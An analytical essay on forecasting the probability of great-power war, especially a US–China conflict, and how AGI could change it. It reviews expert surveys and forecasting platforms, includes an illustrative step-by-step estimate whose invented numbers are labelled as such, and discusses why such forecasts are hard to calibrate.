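*Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, rates 30 possible conflicts in 2026 by likelihood and by their effect on American interests. The Council reports that respondents gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least an even chance of happening that year, but a crisis can end without fighting. They gave 28 of the 30 conflicts at least an even chance. If they were right, at least 14 of them should be expected in a single year. According to the Council, about 620 of the 15,000 people who received the survey answered it, so the respondents may have been unusually worried.

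CSIS surveys use even weaker wording. According to an automated comment on Manifold, 63% of experts called an invasion of Taiwan "possible" within ten years, which even someone who put the chance at 2% could truthfully say. Only 27% of the American experts thought China could carry one out successfully.

Chinese forecasts are harder to find in English. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) summarises a new book in which Yan, a scholar at Tsinghua University, predicts intense competition over technology but a lower risk of direct war. By his own scoring, 82.3% of his earlier predictions for the decade to 2023 were accurate, though many of them may have been easy.

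### War conditional on AGI

Hardly anyone has published a probability of great-power war conditional on AGI arriving. 80,000 Hours lists an AI race as a risk factor for war but doesn't estimate how much it adds to the risk. RAND's Burdette and Demelash call the risk low but don't give a number either. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters from Metaculus assessed AI and nuclear risk between the United States and China, but they were asked which confidence-building measures might succeed rather than how likely war was.

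Conditional questions also attract few forecasters. Metaculus' *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan?* (2024) asks how likely a US–China war would be with and without such a threat. Its 22 forecasters answered 5% in both cases, implying an overall chance of about 5%, while the much larger group answering the unconditional question said 9% in December 2024.

Oscar Delaney's estimates for IAPS come closest to a probability of great-power war over AGI. They imply a 42% chance that China would attack an American superintelligence project and set it back. Delaney does not estimate how often such an attack, which could consist only of hacking, would lead to war.

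A conditional estimate can use Hu and colleagues' method of multiplying the probability of each step given the steps before it. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years, a government comes to fear that a rival's AGI will end its independence | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| That government attacks the rival's AI programme by sabotage or force | 5% | 20% | 50% |
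| The attack grows into a great-power war | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of such a war within ten years | 0.01% | 0.6% | 9% |

Once a government has the fear, the chance of war is the product of the second and third steps, which gives 0.1%, 2% and 15%. No single number in the table is absurd, but the highest result is 900 times the lowest.

The steps also depend on each other, since a belief that AGI will be decisive makes each one more likely. If the three columns are equally likely, the average chance of war is 3.2%. Averaging each row first and then multiplying the averages gives only 1.2%. Multiplying average probabilities for steps that depend on each other can therefore make war look less likely than it is.

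The illustration covers only one way AGI could lead to war. It leaves out an attack by a monopolist trying to keep its lead, and a war over Taiwan made more likely by the race for chips. AGI could also prevent wars. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that a fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, because a weaker challenger could do little once the leader had pulled ahead, though the challenger could still attack before then.

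### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters can show they are reliable by answering many questions that resolve soon. If it rains on about 30% of the days when a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated. Great-power wars are too rare for this test. Even two decades of peace would do little to show which estimate of the annual risk was right, because the chance of twenty years without a great-power war is 90% if the true risk is 0.5% a year, 67% if it is 2% and 36% if it is 5%.

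Long-range forecasts about other rare events have a mixed record. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would seek nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. This gives some reason to listen to specialists on nuclear programmes, but not to assume they can predict wars.

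Forecasting how AGI will affect the risk of war also requires forecasting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%. The superforecasters also gave only about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July of that year. The superforecasters could still be right about nuclear war, but people who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate how soon governments will fear it.

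Most forecasts of great-power war don't separate AI from other causes. For example, a forecaster who gives a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035 might think AGI makes no difference. If the forecaster thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by then, the same 15% could also combine a 25% chance of war with AGI and a 5% chance without it, or the reverse. A forecasting site could distinguish these views by asking for the chance of war twice, once assuming AGI by a certain date and once assuming none. A higher answer with AGI would not prove that AGI causes war, because the same rivalry that speeds up AI development could make war more likely by itself.
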